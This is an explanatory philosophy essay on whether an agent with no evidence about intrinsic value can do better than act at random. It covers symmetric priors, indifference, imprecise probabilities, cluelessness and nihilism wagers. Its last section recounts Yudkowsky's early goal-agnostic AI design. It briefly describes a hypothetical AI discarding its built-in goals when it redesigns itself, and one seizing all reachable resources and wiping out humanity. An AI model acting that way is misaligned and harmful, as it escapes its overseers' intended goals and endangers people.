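# Whether an agent can act well without evidence about what has intrinsic value

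## What does it mean to lack evidence about what is valuable?

Someone who wants to do good has to know what their actions will bring about and which of those results are worth having. Science helps predict the results, while ethics and metaethics deal with their worth. Metaethics is the study of what value is and how anyone could know about it. Some philosophers doubt that the usual sources of belief about value (intuition, upbringing, evolved feeling) have any connection with what is valuable. If they are right, an agent could know a great deal about what its actions will cause and still have no evidence about which results are valuable.

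In an extreme case, an agent knows every natural fact about the world, meaning every fact of the kind found in physics, biology or psychology. It knows where each molecule is, what each animal feels, and what each of its possible actions would cause. It wants to promote whatever is valuable but has no information about which outcomes are valuable. It can use its resources to prevent suffering or to paint things purple. According to one objection, good intentions are useless to this agent, because trying to do good has no advantage over acting at random, and preventing suffering is no more likely to be valuable than painting the landscape purple.

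### The vocabulary

A thing has *intrinsic value* if it is valuable for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is valuable because of what it leads to. Money is the stock example of instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes how money buys televisions and lattes, which lead to enjoyable Sundays and caffeine highs. Each of these may be good only for what comes next, until the chain reaches something with intrinsic value. Pleasure has been a candidate since Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces a much longer list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and a good reputation. Painting things purple stands for an *arbitrary goal*, an aim that nobody has apparent reason to think valuable in itself. The agent in the example can work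 out what a tin of paint could be used to bring about, but it doesn't know which results have intrinsic value.

To *promote* value is to bring about more of what is valuable. If pleasure is valuable, telling a good joke promotes value. A *value function* is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is. One value function subtracts a point for every hour of suffering, and another adds a point for every square metre of purple. Reversing the sign of every number turns a value function into its opposite, so the first function would add a point for every hour of suffering. The *expected value* of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a rescue attempt with a one-in-four chance of saving eight people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of two lives.

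A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before considering particular evidence. For example, a card player gives hearts a one in four chance before turning the card over. Here the hypotheses are value functions. A prior is *symmetric* if it gives every value function the same probability as its exact opposite, such as 3 per cent each to the function that subtracts points for suffering and the one that adds them.

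*Value realism* is the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or wants. The forum post *Debate* calls such truths "stance independent" and compares them to the fact that its writer has arms, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A realist can hold that torture would be bad even in a society where everyone approved of it. *Anti-realism* here means the view that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so that suffering is bad because creatures mind it. *Nihilism* is the view that nothing is valuable and there are no reasons to do anything, in which case the rescue and the paint would be equally pointless.

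The agent's problem is most severe under *non-naturalist realism*, the view that facts about value cannot be reduced to facts about the natural world. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no description in natural terms could capture what "good" means, because we can always sensibly ask whether a thing that fits the description is good. Philosophers still disagree about his argument. If its conclusion is correct, an agent could know every natural fact and still not know what is good. If being valuable were instead a natural property, such as being pleasant, an agent that knew every natural fact would already know the facts about value, though it might not recognise them as such.

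An observation E is evidence about a value function V if P(V | E), the probability that V is correct given E, differs from P(V), the probability that V is correct before observing E. Equivalently, E is evidence about V if E is more or less likely when V is correct than when it isn't. An agent lacks evidence about value when everything it observes was equally likely whichever value function is correct. For example, seeing a burned dog whimper doesn't give the agent evidence that pain is bad, because the dog would have whimpered even if pain were good.

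Moore also proposed that we can find out whether something has intrinsic value by considering it as if it existed in absolute isolation and judging whether its existence would be good. Someone who considers pleasure this way will probably judge it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question of whether that judgement is evidence to moral epistemology. The objection depends on the judgement not being evidence.

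### Milder kinds of ignorance

Most people who are unsure about ethics have more to go on than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that animals of a certain species have moral standing, and who could do something that very slightly benefits a human being but massively harms those animals. One rule is to follow whichever moral theory one finds most probable. This rule permits the act, because the person thinks it 51 per cent likely that the animals lack moral standing. Another rule is to weigh both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true, which makes the act look reckless.

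The person in the example can apply either rule because arguments and intuitions have shifted the probabilities one way or another. This is ordinary moral uncertainty, in which someone has some evidence but not certainty. Often the views under consideration also agree on something. Someone torn between the view that only welfare matters and the view that both welfare and beauty matter is still sure that welfare matters. The agent with the purple paint has no comparable certainty about what matters.

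People can also be ignorant of the consequences of their acts. Suppose a person can pick up a pen with either hand and, through a long chain of tiny effects, one choice will lead to more destructive typhoons over the next thousand years than the other. Nobody has any evidence about which choice that is. Hilary Greaves defends treating the two possibilities as equally likely, so that the typhoons give no reason to prefer either hand. James Lenman, who developed the problem into an objection to consequentialism (the view that one ought to do whatever would be best), doubts that there is a principle of indifference strong enough to justify this. Greaves thinks the real difficulty lies in cases where there is evidence on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh it.

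But everyone in that debate can assume that typhoons are bad. The agent that knows every natural fact could identify the hand and count the typhoons, but could not say whether to hope for more or fewer of them.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which is about states of the world, and axiological uncertainty, which is about the nature and scope of one's own values. Axiological uncertainty is close to the purple-paint problem but not quite the same. An agent unsure of its own values can study itself, but an agent that accepts value realism wants to know what is valuable regardless of its own values. Even perfect self-knowledge would help it only if those values were evidence of what is valuable. The objection concerns an agent that has no evidence at all about what is valuable.

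### Two senses of acting well

An agent might act well in the sense of bringing about what is in fact valuable, or in the sense of choosing reasonably given its evidence. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson 1991) describes a case in which these differ. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

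If B is the cure, prescribing B would in fact be best. Yet it seems clear that Jill ought to prescribe A, and we would blame her for gambling on B even if it cured the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy values a complete cure at +100, a partial one at +90, and death at −100. With B and C equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected value of 90. Jill knows that A is not the best drug, while B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best. Choosing reasonably is therefore different even from choosing whatever is most likely to turn out best.

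According to Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013), Fred Feldman rejects Jackson's verdict, insisting in a case with the same structure that the right drug is the one that would actually be best. Mason agrees with Jackson and defends *prospectivism*, the view that the right act is roughly the one it would be rational to choose given the agent's unavoidable limits.

On her analysis, a verdict about what is prospectively best needs beliefs about the situation, probabilities, and values, and each of these can be more or less objective. The values can be those the agent actually has, those it would be reasonable for it to have, or the correct ones, if there are any. On Mason's reading, Jackson's account uses the correct ones. This choice is easy to miss in the drug case, where it hardly matters because Jill already knows that death is worse than a rash.

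In a version of the case where it does matter, Jill knows which drug is which but has no evidence about whether John's recovery is better than his death. If recovery is better, one of the drugs is still the best one, and she may happen to pick it. She would then have acted well in the sense of bringing about what is valuable. But she can no longer use the numbers +100, +90 and −100, and anyone who puts them into the calculation for her assumes she knows something she doesn't. So the objection is about reasonable choice, where values count only as far as the agent's evidence supports them. It allows that an agent could do a great deal of good by luck.

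### The objection in steps

The premises are these.

1. Some things may be valuable, and which things they are does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Nothing the agent observes, feels or believes is evidence about which value function is correct.
3. No act open to the agent would lead to such evidence later, either for the agent or for anyone else who might act on it.
4. Before any evidence, every value function is exactly as probable as its opposite.
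5. Before any evidence, preventing suffering is no likelier to be valuable than painting things purple, or than any other arbitrary goal.
6. An agent that wants to promote value has reason to choose one act over another only if the act has a higher expected value.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that every act has the same expected value, because each value function and its opposite cancel out. Given premise 6 as well, trying to do good has no advantage over acting at random. Premises 2 and 5 imply that the agent should think preventing suffering is no more likely to be valuable than painting things purple.

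Neither premise 4 nor premise 5 implies the other, though they look alike. An agent might think there is a 30 per cent chance that preventing suffering is good and a 30 per cent chance that it is bad, but only a 1 per cent chance of each for purple paint. That prior can satisfy premise 4, and all acts would still tie. But it violates premise 5, because it makes suffering far more likely than paint to matter.

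Anti-realists deny premise 1. If value depends on what agents care about, an agent that knows every natural fact, including what it cares about, does not lack evidence about what is valuable. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* takes this view, arguing that even if moral realism is false, what people do still matters to them.

People who trust moral conviction reject premise 2 because they think the apparent badness of suffering is itself some reason to believe that suffering is bad. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a forum post, opens its case for moral realism by warning that there are superficially clever arguments for vast numbers of crazy sceptical conclusions. Others reject premise 2 because of what suffering is like. According to hedonism, as *Precis of The Feeling of Value* presents it, only experiences are intrinsically good or bad, and the bad ones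 are those that feel bad. A hedonist can add that someone in agony is already acquainted with its badness and needs no further evidence of it.

Those who hope to learn more through further inquiry deny premise 3. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, explores the idea that learning what one ought to do is itself useful. *Promoting Value As Such* (2013) recommends helping other people, or one's future self, to recognise valuable states of affairs. An agent can aim to do this without first settling which states are valuable.

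One reply to premises 4 and 5 is that value could not be just anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether it is possible that one should maximise helium. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) answers that the basic truths about value are necessary and that people know them, if at all, independently of experience, so it is unclear in what deep sense the mistaken views were ever possible.

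Premise 6 has opponents too. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold that an agent's beliefs and evidence about basic moral principles don't affect what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their views together as externalism. On their view, if the true principles require preventing suffering, the agent ought to prevent it whether or not it has evidence for those principles.

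A wager need not deny any premise outright. Reducing Suffering describes the best-known wager, which it rejects. Let P be the probability that moral realism is true, and suppose that nothing matters if it is false. The expected value of an act is then P × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0, and the second term doesn't affect how acts compare, however small P is. An agent that finds premise 2 very probable could reason in the same way. If it has no evidence, all its acts tie, so it may as well choose based on the small chance that its evidence is real.

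## Without any information about value, is trying to do good better than acting at random?

If an agent gives every value function the same probability as its opposite, trying to do good has no higher expected value than tossing a coin. A short calculation proves this for any set of value functions the agent considers.

### Why every act comes out at zero

Suppose an agent can either spare an animal an hour of suffering or paint a fence purple. It considers only two value functions. The first, V, assigns +1 to sparing the animal and −1 to painting the fence, and the second, −V, reverses these values. The agent has no evidence for either function and gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

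| | If V is correct | If −V is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve suffering | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paint the fence | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relief has an expected value of 0.5 × (+1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and so does paint. Flipping a coin to choose between them also has an expected value of 0, whichever value function is correct, because each act is equally likely.

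The same thing happens with any number of acts and value functions. Let E(a, V) be the expected value of act a if V is correct. Under −V every outcome's number changes sign, so E(a, −V) = −E(a, V). To get the overall expected value of the act, the agent multiplies E(a, V) by P(V) for each value function and adds up the results. Together, V and −V contribute

P(V) × E(a, V) + P(−V) × E(a, −V) = P(V) × E(a, V) − P(V) × E(a, V) = 0.

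Every value function cancels with its opposite in this way. The function that gives every outcome zero is its own opposite and adds nothing. So every act has an expected value of zero, and so does a random choice among acts. Observing the world doesn't help, because by premise 2 no observation changes the probabilities.

To try to do good, the agent would have to choose a value function and pursue it. Whichever one it chooses, the exact opposite is just as likely to be correct.

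The proof assumes that an act's consequences are equally probable whether V or −V is correct. The assumption would be false if, for example, a creator who knew what was valuable had arranged the world to produce more of it. But then the world's arrangement would be evidence about value, contrary to premise 2.

The sum must also have a definite total. If the agent allows for larger and larger values whose probabilities shrink too slowly, the positive terms can add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. The total then depends on the order in which the terms are added, so acts have no expected value. This can't happen if there is a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be.

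Trying to do good has the same expected value as tossing a coin, but it is riskier. An agent that faces the choice in the table a hundred times and always picks relief will finish at either +100 or −100. If it tosses a coin each time, it will probably finish within ten points of zero, because its good and bad choices mostly offset each other. An agent that disliked risk would therefore prefer the coin.

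### How little it takes to break the tie

If the agent thought relief 51 per cent likely to be worth +1 and 49 per cent likely to be worth −1, relief would have an expected value of 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02. If value adds up across animals, sparing a million of them an hour of suffering each would have an expected value of +20,000, and tossing a coin to decide whether to spare them would no longer be as good as sparing them.

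Repeating the act wouldn't make success more certain. A casino with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet is almost sure to profit over a million bets, because the bets are independent. But the agent's million acts of relief all depend on a single fact about value, so there is still a 49 per cent chance that every one of them made things worse.

Knowing that the two probabilities are not exactly equal doesn't help an agent unless it knows which is larger. If it finds 51–49 and 49–51 equally reasonable and averages them, it gets 50–50. It needs a reason to think one is larger, and that reason might come from some limit on what could be valuable.

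### When outcomes can swap places

Acts can also tie when the prior doesn't contain opposites. For example, swapping two values turns a function that gives relief 7 and paint 2 into one that gives relief 2 and paint 7. If the prior gives the swapped function the same probability as the original, for every value function and every pair of outcomes, then all outcomes have the same average value, because each is as likely as any other to get a given number. An act is a set of chances of various outcomes, so every act has that average value too.

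This c need not be zero. An agent might be certain that one of relief, paint and silence is worth +1 and the other two are worth 0. If it thinks each is equally likely to be the valuable one, each has an expected value of 1/3. All acts then tie, even though no value function in the prior is the opposite of another. This prior also satisfies premise 5, because it makes relief no more likely to be valuable than paint.

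Swapping is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose an agent with a prior that allows swapping learned that a world with one burned dog is bad. It should then think a world with two burned dogs is no more likely to be bad than a world with a purple fence, because all the remaining outcomes are still interchangeable. Anyone who expects similar outcomes to have similar values must reject such a prior. They can still accept the pairing of opposites, because reversing the sign of every value leaves similar outcomes with similar values.

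### Why should the probabilities be equal?

The usual argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, according to which an agent should give alternatives equal probability if it has no more reason to believe one than another. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, you should be 50 per cent confident that it will land heads.

But the answer can depend on how one divides up the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is it that a given cube has sides shorter than half a foot? If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But these are the cubes whose faces have an area of less than a quarter of a square foot, so if equal ranges of area are equally probable,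 the answer is 1/4. If equal ranges of volume are equally probable, it is 1/8. Nothing we know about the factory favours one of these answers over the others.

Hypotheses about value raise the same difficulty. Suppose good counts as +1, bad as −1 and neutral as 0. If the agent gives "relief is good" and "relief is not good" 50 per cent each, then splits the second equally between "bad" and "neutral", relief has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. If it starts with "bad" and "not bad", the expected value is −0.25. If it starts with "good", "bad" and "neutral", each gets a third and the expected value is zero. Only the three-way division stays the same when "good" and "bad" are swapped, which is some reason to prefer it.

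The swapping argument is more exposed to the problem. If the agent considers two candidates for the one valuable thing, relief and purple paint, each gets a probability of 50 per cent. If the agent counts lilac and violet paint separately, relief drops to a third. If the agent counts paint once but distinguishes relief from pain, grief and fear, relief rises to three quarters. Greaves discusses a similar case in *Cluelessness* (2016), about the colour of a book taken from a shelf, and points out that counting turquoise as a separate colour is no more natural than leaving it out.

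Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because the paradoxes refute only an unrestricted version of it. Researchers usually assume a flat prior in medical trials, for example, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds to accept a doctor's estimate of what a test result means. She thinks the principle holds where every possibility has an exact counterpart that is just as plausible, though nobody has yet worked out the correct general restriction.

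"Suffering is bad" has an exact counterpart, "suffering is good", but the two may not be equally plausible. Greaves relies on intuition to recognise the cases where indifference is appropriate, and most people's intuition is that suffering is much more likely to be bad than good. A defender of the objection can dismiss that intuition, since premise 2 denies that convictions about value are evidence. That removes a reason for thinking the two hypotheses unequal in probability, but to conclude that they are equal, the defender still needs the claim that an agent with no reason to favour either should split its confidence evenly.

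### What if the agent has no definite probabilities?

Some philosophers deny that claim. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) discusses John Norton's complaint that Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, can't tell neutral evidence from disconfirming evidence. An agent with no idea which of a hundred candidates is valuable might give each a probability of 1 per cent, but it might give the same probability to a candidate it had strong evidence against.

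Benétreau-Dupin's alternative is *imprecise probabilities*, which represent an agent's belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has seen tossed. If belief is represented by a single probability, heads gets 50 per cent for both coins. With imprecise probabilities, heads still gets 50 per cent for the fair coin, but can get the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent for the unknown coin.

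In other cases, no symmetry suggests a probability of 50 per cent. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), Elga imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. An agent that knows nothing about value might be equally unsure what probabilities to assign.

Let p be the probability that V is correct in the earlier example. Relief then has an expected value of 2p − 1, paint has 1 − 2p, and the coin has 0 whatever p is. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the expected values of relief and paint can each be anything from −1 to +1, and the agent needs a new rule for choosing.

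One candidate is the *maximality rule*, which the forum post *A note against the maximality rule* describes and criticises. Under this rule, an agent should prefer one act to another only if the first has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The rule therefore permits relief, paint and the coin. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative does better on any function in the set. This rule forbids all three, because relief does best when p is 0.9 and paint does best when p is 0.1. She also considers a rule that leaves it indeterminate which acts are permissible, and finds this the most promising explanation of why some choices feel so uncomfortable.

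None of these rules favours relief over the coin. An agent that judged each act by its lowest possible expected value would choose the coin, because the coin is never worth less than 0, while relief or paint could be worth −1.

Elga thinks imprecise probabilities allow foolish choices. In the encyclopedia's version of his argument, an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and can take either or both of two bets. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, yet the maximality rule permits the agent to refuse each bet when it comes up. Elga has since accepted that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both.

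The argument doesn't apply to a choice between a value function V and its opposite, −V. No combination of acts can guarantee a gain, because its value under −V is the negative of its value under V.

A more serious problem is that an agent whose probabilities cover the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent can't learn. Suppose it finds evidence that is nine times as likely if relief is good as if relief is bad. A probability of 1 per cent would rise to about 8 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 90. But 0 and 100 wouldn't change, so the agent would still have the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *belief inertia*.

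The agent could avoid inertia by starting with a narrower range, such as 10 to 90 per cent, but choosing that range over 15 to 85 seems arbitrary. Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that the imprecise view faces the same worries about arbitrariness that were meant to motivate it. She proposes instead that an agent be uncertain about what it ought to believe. If the agent has no reason to lean either way on that question and averages the answers, it seems to return to 50 per cent and a tie.

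### Ties and incomparable acts

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. An indifferent person has concluded that the options are equally good, while an undecided person has reached no such conclusion.

The usual test for whether two options are tied or incomparable is to improve one slightly. Suppose someone has no preference between two jobs, and one employer offers an extra £10 a year. If the jobs were tied, the person would now prefer that job. If they still have no preference, the jobs were incomparable for them.

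This test requires something known to be good. An agent with no evidence about value doesn't know whether £10, an hour of pleasure or another coat of purple would make an outcome better or worse, so it can't use the test. The agent could instead imagine an act becoming slightly more likely to be good. If the probability that relief is good were exactly 50 per cent, a one-point rise would give relief an expected value of +0.02 and break the tie. If the probability were a range of 30 to 70 per cent, the same rise would move relief's expected value from between −0.4 and +0.4 to between −0.38 and +0.42, and the agent would still have no preference.

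The objection's conclusion depends on this distinction. If acts tie, trying to do good is exactly as good in expectation as acting at random. If they are incomparable, trying to do good is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as acting at random. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* similarly suggests that we may have no reason to think most efforts to improve the far future are good, bad, or precisely neutral in expectation.

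### Comparison with ignorance of consequences

The pen and the typhoons are a case of what philosophers call *cluelessness*. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, Lenman argues in his 2000 paper that actions that affect who comes to exist plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects, and that the foreseeable effects are tiny in comparison.

Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, so everything those children do is partly a result of stopping. Greaves argues that these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, because for every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. She concludes that only the foreseeable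 effects contribute to an act's expected value. She doesn't think the unforeseeable effects cancel out in reality, because if each one is like a random step towards better or worse, their total tends to move further from zero as they add up.

This resembles the cancelling of V and −V, but after the unforeseeable effects cancel, the value of getting the old lady across the road still counts in favour of helping her. That value disappears too when every value function cancels with its opposite.

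Greaves calls cases like this *simple* cluelessness, and harder cases with evidence on both sides *complex* cluelessness. Her main example of the complex kind is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. She thinks no plausible principle requires equal probabilities here. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that inscrutable indirect effects, combined with the maximality rule, are in tension with many priorities that effective altruists have proposed.

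An agent with no evidence about value is closer to simple cluelessness, because it has no conflicting reasons to weigh. Someone who has read a lot of ethics and can't decide between the arguments is closer to complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, equal probabilities are harder to justify even in the simple cases, and so is the claim that an agent's acts tie when it knows nothing about value.

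Recent work has concentrated on *unawareness*, the fact that many possible consequences of our actions haven't occurred to us. In *Resource guide*, DiGiovanni (2025) holds that, once we take our limitations seriously, we are clueless about our overall impact on the world. He restated the argument in 2026 and asked for critiques. According to one reply, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, DiGiovanni thinks that preferring one act to another requires an argument that idealised agents, who could add up all the possible consequences, would find that the preferred act has the higher expected value. The reply points out that we might reach their verdict without doing the sums ourselves.

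In the purple-paint problem, the agent already knows all the consequences of its acts and the acts still tie, so idealising its knowledge of consequences would not break the tie. To reach a verdict indirectly, for example by trusting a wiser adviser, the agent would need some sign that the adviser knows what is valuable, and premise 2 rules out any such sign.

There may also be value functions that nobody has thought of. Each has an opposite, so they would also cancel if the agent gave each one the same probability as its opposite. But it is hard to see how the agent could give a definite probability to a value function it can't describe, which is another argument for imprecise probabilities.

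Some replies to Lenman depend on knowing what is good. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown uses statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow them. This argument only works if we can tell better consequences from worse ones. Hospital records can show which treatments keep patients alive, but an agent without evidence about value doesn't know whether keeping them alive is good.

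*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, replies that cluelessness couldn't undermine consequentialism, because the question of what fundamentally matters comes before the question of whether we can reliably track it. That may be a good defence of a moral theory, but an agent with no evidence about value can't answer the first question.

### Blame and success

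If all acts tie, any choice is reasonable given the agent's evidence, whether it relieves suffering, paints fences or tosses a coin. Suppose it paints fences and suffering is bad. It has left animals in pain that it could have helped, but it is no more to blame than someone who guessed a coin toss wrong. If its probabilities are imprecise, the maximality rule still permits whatever it does. The stricter rule forbids every option, but it is hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule it could not follow.

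An agent with a symmetric prior about value has no reason to expect that trying to do good will bring about more value than acting at random. For example, an agent that always relieves suffering will do good every time if relief is good and harm every time if relief is bad, and it must think these two results equally likely.

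## Can an agent with no goals reason its way to one?

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, believed that an AI could start with no goals and work out by logic that it should have one. His argument, which applies to any agent that doesn't know what is valuable, is a wager. The agent can't show that anything matters, but it loses nothing by acting as if something does.

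### The blank slate

Yudkowsky (1999) explained the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Re: FAQ Additions*, a post to the Extropians mailing list. The AI starts with no goals and considers two hypotheses, that some goal has nonzero value and that every goal has zero value. It doesn't know how probable either one is.

As in the wager for moral realism, the hypothesis that no goal has value does not affect which choice is better, because all the AI's choices are equally good if it is true. An act that is better than another by 10 if some goal has value is better in expectation by 5 when the chance that some goal has value is 50 per cent, and by 0.01 when the chance is 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI can always act as if some goal has value. He distinguished this from assuming that one does, since the AI can still think it very likely that none does.

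At this point the AI has a goal, G, but doesn't know what G is or how much it is worth. To choose an action based on G, it needs some general knowledge. Yudkowsky's example is the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. This rule makes thinking about G the AI's first task.

In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky recalled how he had got from there to the much bigger project of building a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. He had reasoned that the meaning of life was probably too hard a question for humans, who are still arguing about it, but that a superintelligence could answer it. He concluded that people should build one, and that if nothing matters, building one is no worse than doing anything else. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000), he told a wider audience that humanity's role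 in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors".

### What is left after nihilism cancels

If nihilism gives every act the same value, it cancels out when an agent compares acts. But cancelling it still leaves every value function on which something matters. Suppose an agent gives nihilism a probability of 90 per cent, and gives 5 per cent each to the view that relieving suffering is worth +1 and the view that it is worth −1. Relief has an expected value of 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. If the agent sets nihilism aside and rescales the other two probabilities to 50 per cent each, relief has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The agent is now acting as if something matters, but it still has no reason to relieve suffering.

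Yudkowsky required only that G's value not be zero, so G could be bad. In that case, anything that helps to achieve G does harm. One can treat preventing a bad thing as a good goal, but the agent still doesn't know whether G or its prevention is the good one.

An agent can start building a superintelligence without knowing what G is, but this would help only if the superintelligence could find evidence about value, which premise 3 of the objection denies. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky admits that he had avoided thinking too hard about where the superintelligence would get a procedure for discovering morality if he couldn't write one into its starting state.

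It is also unclear why a mind with no goals would do the calculation. An agent that works out which act has the highest expected value and then does it is already pursuing a goal. A mind with no tendency to pursue value could accept that something might be valuable and do nothing about it. So the argument can only work for an agent that already wants to promote value but doesn't know what is valuable. The agent with the purple paint is like this, so it can at least begin the argument.

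### Bostrom's proposal and the March revision

Yudkowsky told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, and that he could derive this in a formal system. Bostrom first replied "What?!?" He then suggested, as a compromise, that people could start superintelligences with respect for human rights as a fundamental value if they were free to think about morality. He thought that if there was an objective morality, they would discover it and change their values accordingly.

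Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as the outcome of a rational debate, but he preferred to give the AI no initial goals. Suppose its programmers told it to make humans happy. The AI would know this and would form its own estimate of the value of human happiness. Yudkowsky expected that estimate to be "probably but not necessarily positive" and to differ at least slightly from the built-in one. He worried that even a small conflict between the two could drive the AI insane.

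The AI's estimate would be positive only if the programmers' wishes were evidence about what is valuable, and they aren't if premise 2 is true. The AI would learn what its programmers wanted but would still think human happiness is as likely to be bad as good.

Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs that differed only in their goals. Bostrom's had a built-in goal of maximising joy, while Yudkowsky's had only the unknown goal G, which for the sake of comparison he tied to pleasure and pain instead of to the usefulness of superintelligence. He thought the two would make nearly identical choices until they redesigned themselves. Bostrom's AI might then discard its goal as an accident of the old design, whereas Yudkowsky's could reconstruct its goal from the reasons stored throughout its knowledge.

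This may be a good point about engineering, but it makes the original argument look weaker. The same logic produced an AI that promotes joy when Yudkowsky tied G to pleasure, and one that promotes superintelligence when he tied G to intelligence. If he had tied G to the color purple, it would have produced an AI that promotes purple. All the guidance came from the link he chose, and the cancelling step gave him no reason to choose one link over another.

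A month later, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported that he had separated the argument from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option in any choice is "most correct", to which readers could add "to the AI". This makes the argument available to people who reject value realism. Yudkowsky claimed that the assumption was enough information to make the choice, but it doesn't help the AI choose. Someone who knows that exactly one of two identical doors is the right one still has to guess.

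### Why Yudkowsky gave it up

By September 2000, in *Re: Goals*, Yudkowsky had accepted that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". He later wrote in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (September 2008) that he had changed his mind when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless.

He already had an answer, that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But people with such preferences would have a motive to oppose his project, and their opposition could prevent good from being done if life turned out to be meaningful. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably prefer not to die whether or not life had meaning. So he started to work out what fallback morality an AI should have, and having to specify one in detail made morality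 seem less mysterious to him.

Looking back, Yudkowsky thought his main error had been to equate what is right with what an argument could compel any mind to do. He had also thought of value as a substance that a meaningless world lacked. He pointed out that the cancelling argument works just as well if every outcome has a value of 100, so the possibility that everything is equally meaningful cancels too. The argument sets aside any hypothesis on which all acts tie and leaves the agent with the hypotheses that favor different acts.

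The young Yudkowsky argued that anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that doing so was right, or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for complaint. He overlooked the possibility that a superintelligence might do something wrong, because he assumed that any superintelligence would do what was right.

He abandoned that assumption when he began to think of intelligence as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process could steer towards anything, depending on its utility function (the numbers it gives to outcomes). In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he concludes that his old design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. These tools help with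 almost any goal, so an AI pursuing an unknown G has reason to collect them, but it has no reason to use them unless it learns what G is.

### The philosophers' wagers

The philosopher Jacob Ross defended a similar step in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). He distinguished believing a theory from accepting it as a guide to action. He argued that someone may have strong reason to believe that no act is better than any other, and still have strong reason to ignore that theory when deciding what to do, because it gives no basis for choosing one act over another. They should decide using theories that rank some acts above others.

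Guy Kahane's 2017 wager is about whether to believe in nihilism. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter what we believe. But if some things do matter and we wrongly conclude that nothing does, we may stop caring about them. *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics* (O'Neill, 2023) lays out the choice as a decision matrix, shown below with the outcomes filled in.

| | Nothing matters | Things matter and our beliefs about value are roughly right | Things matter and our beliefs about value are wrong |
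|---|---|---|---|
| Believe that some things matter | No value | Better | Could be better or worse |
| Believe that nothing matters | No value | Worse | Could be better or worse |

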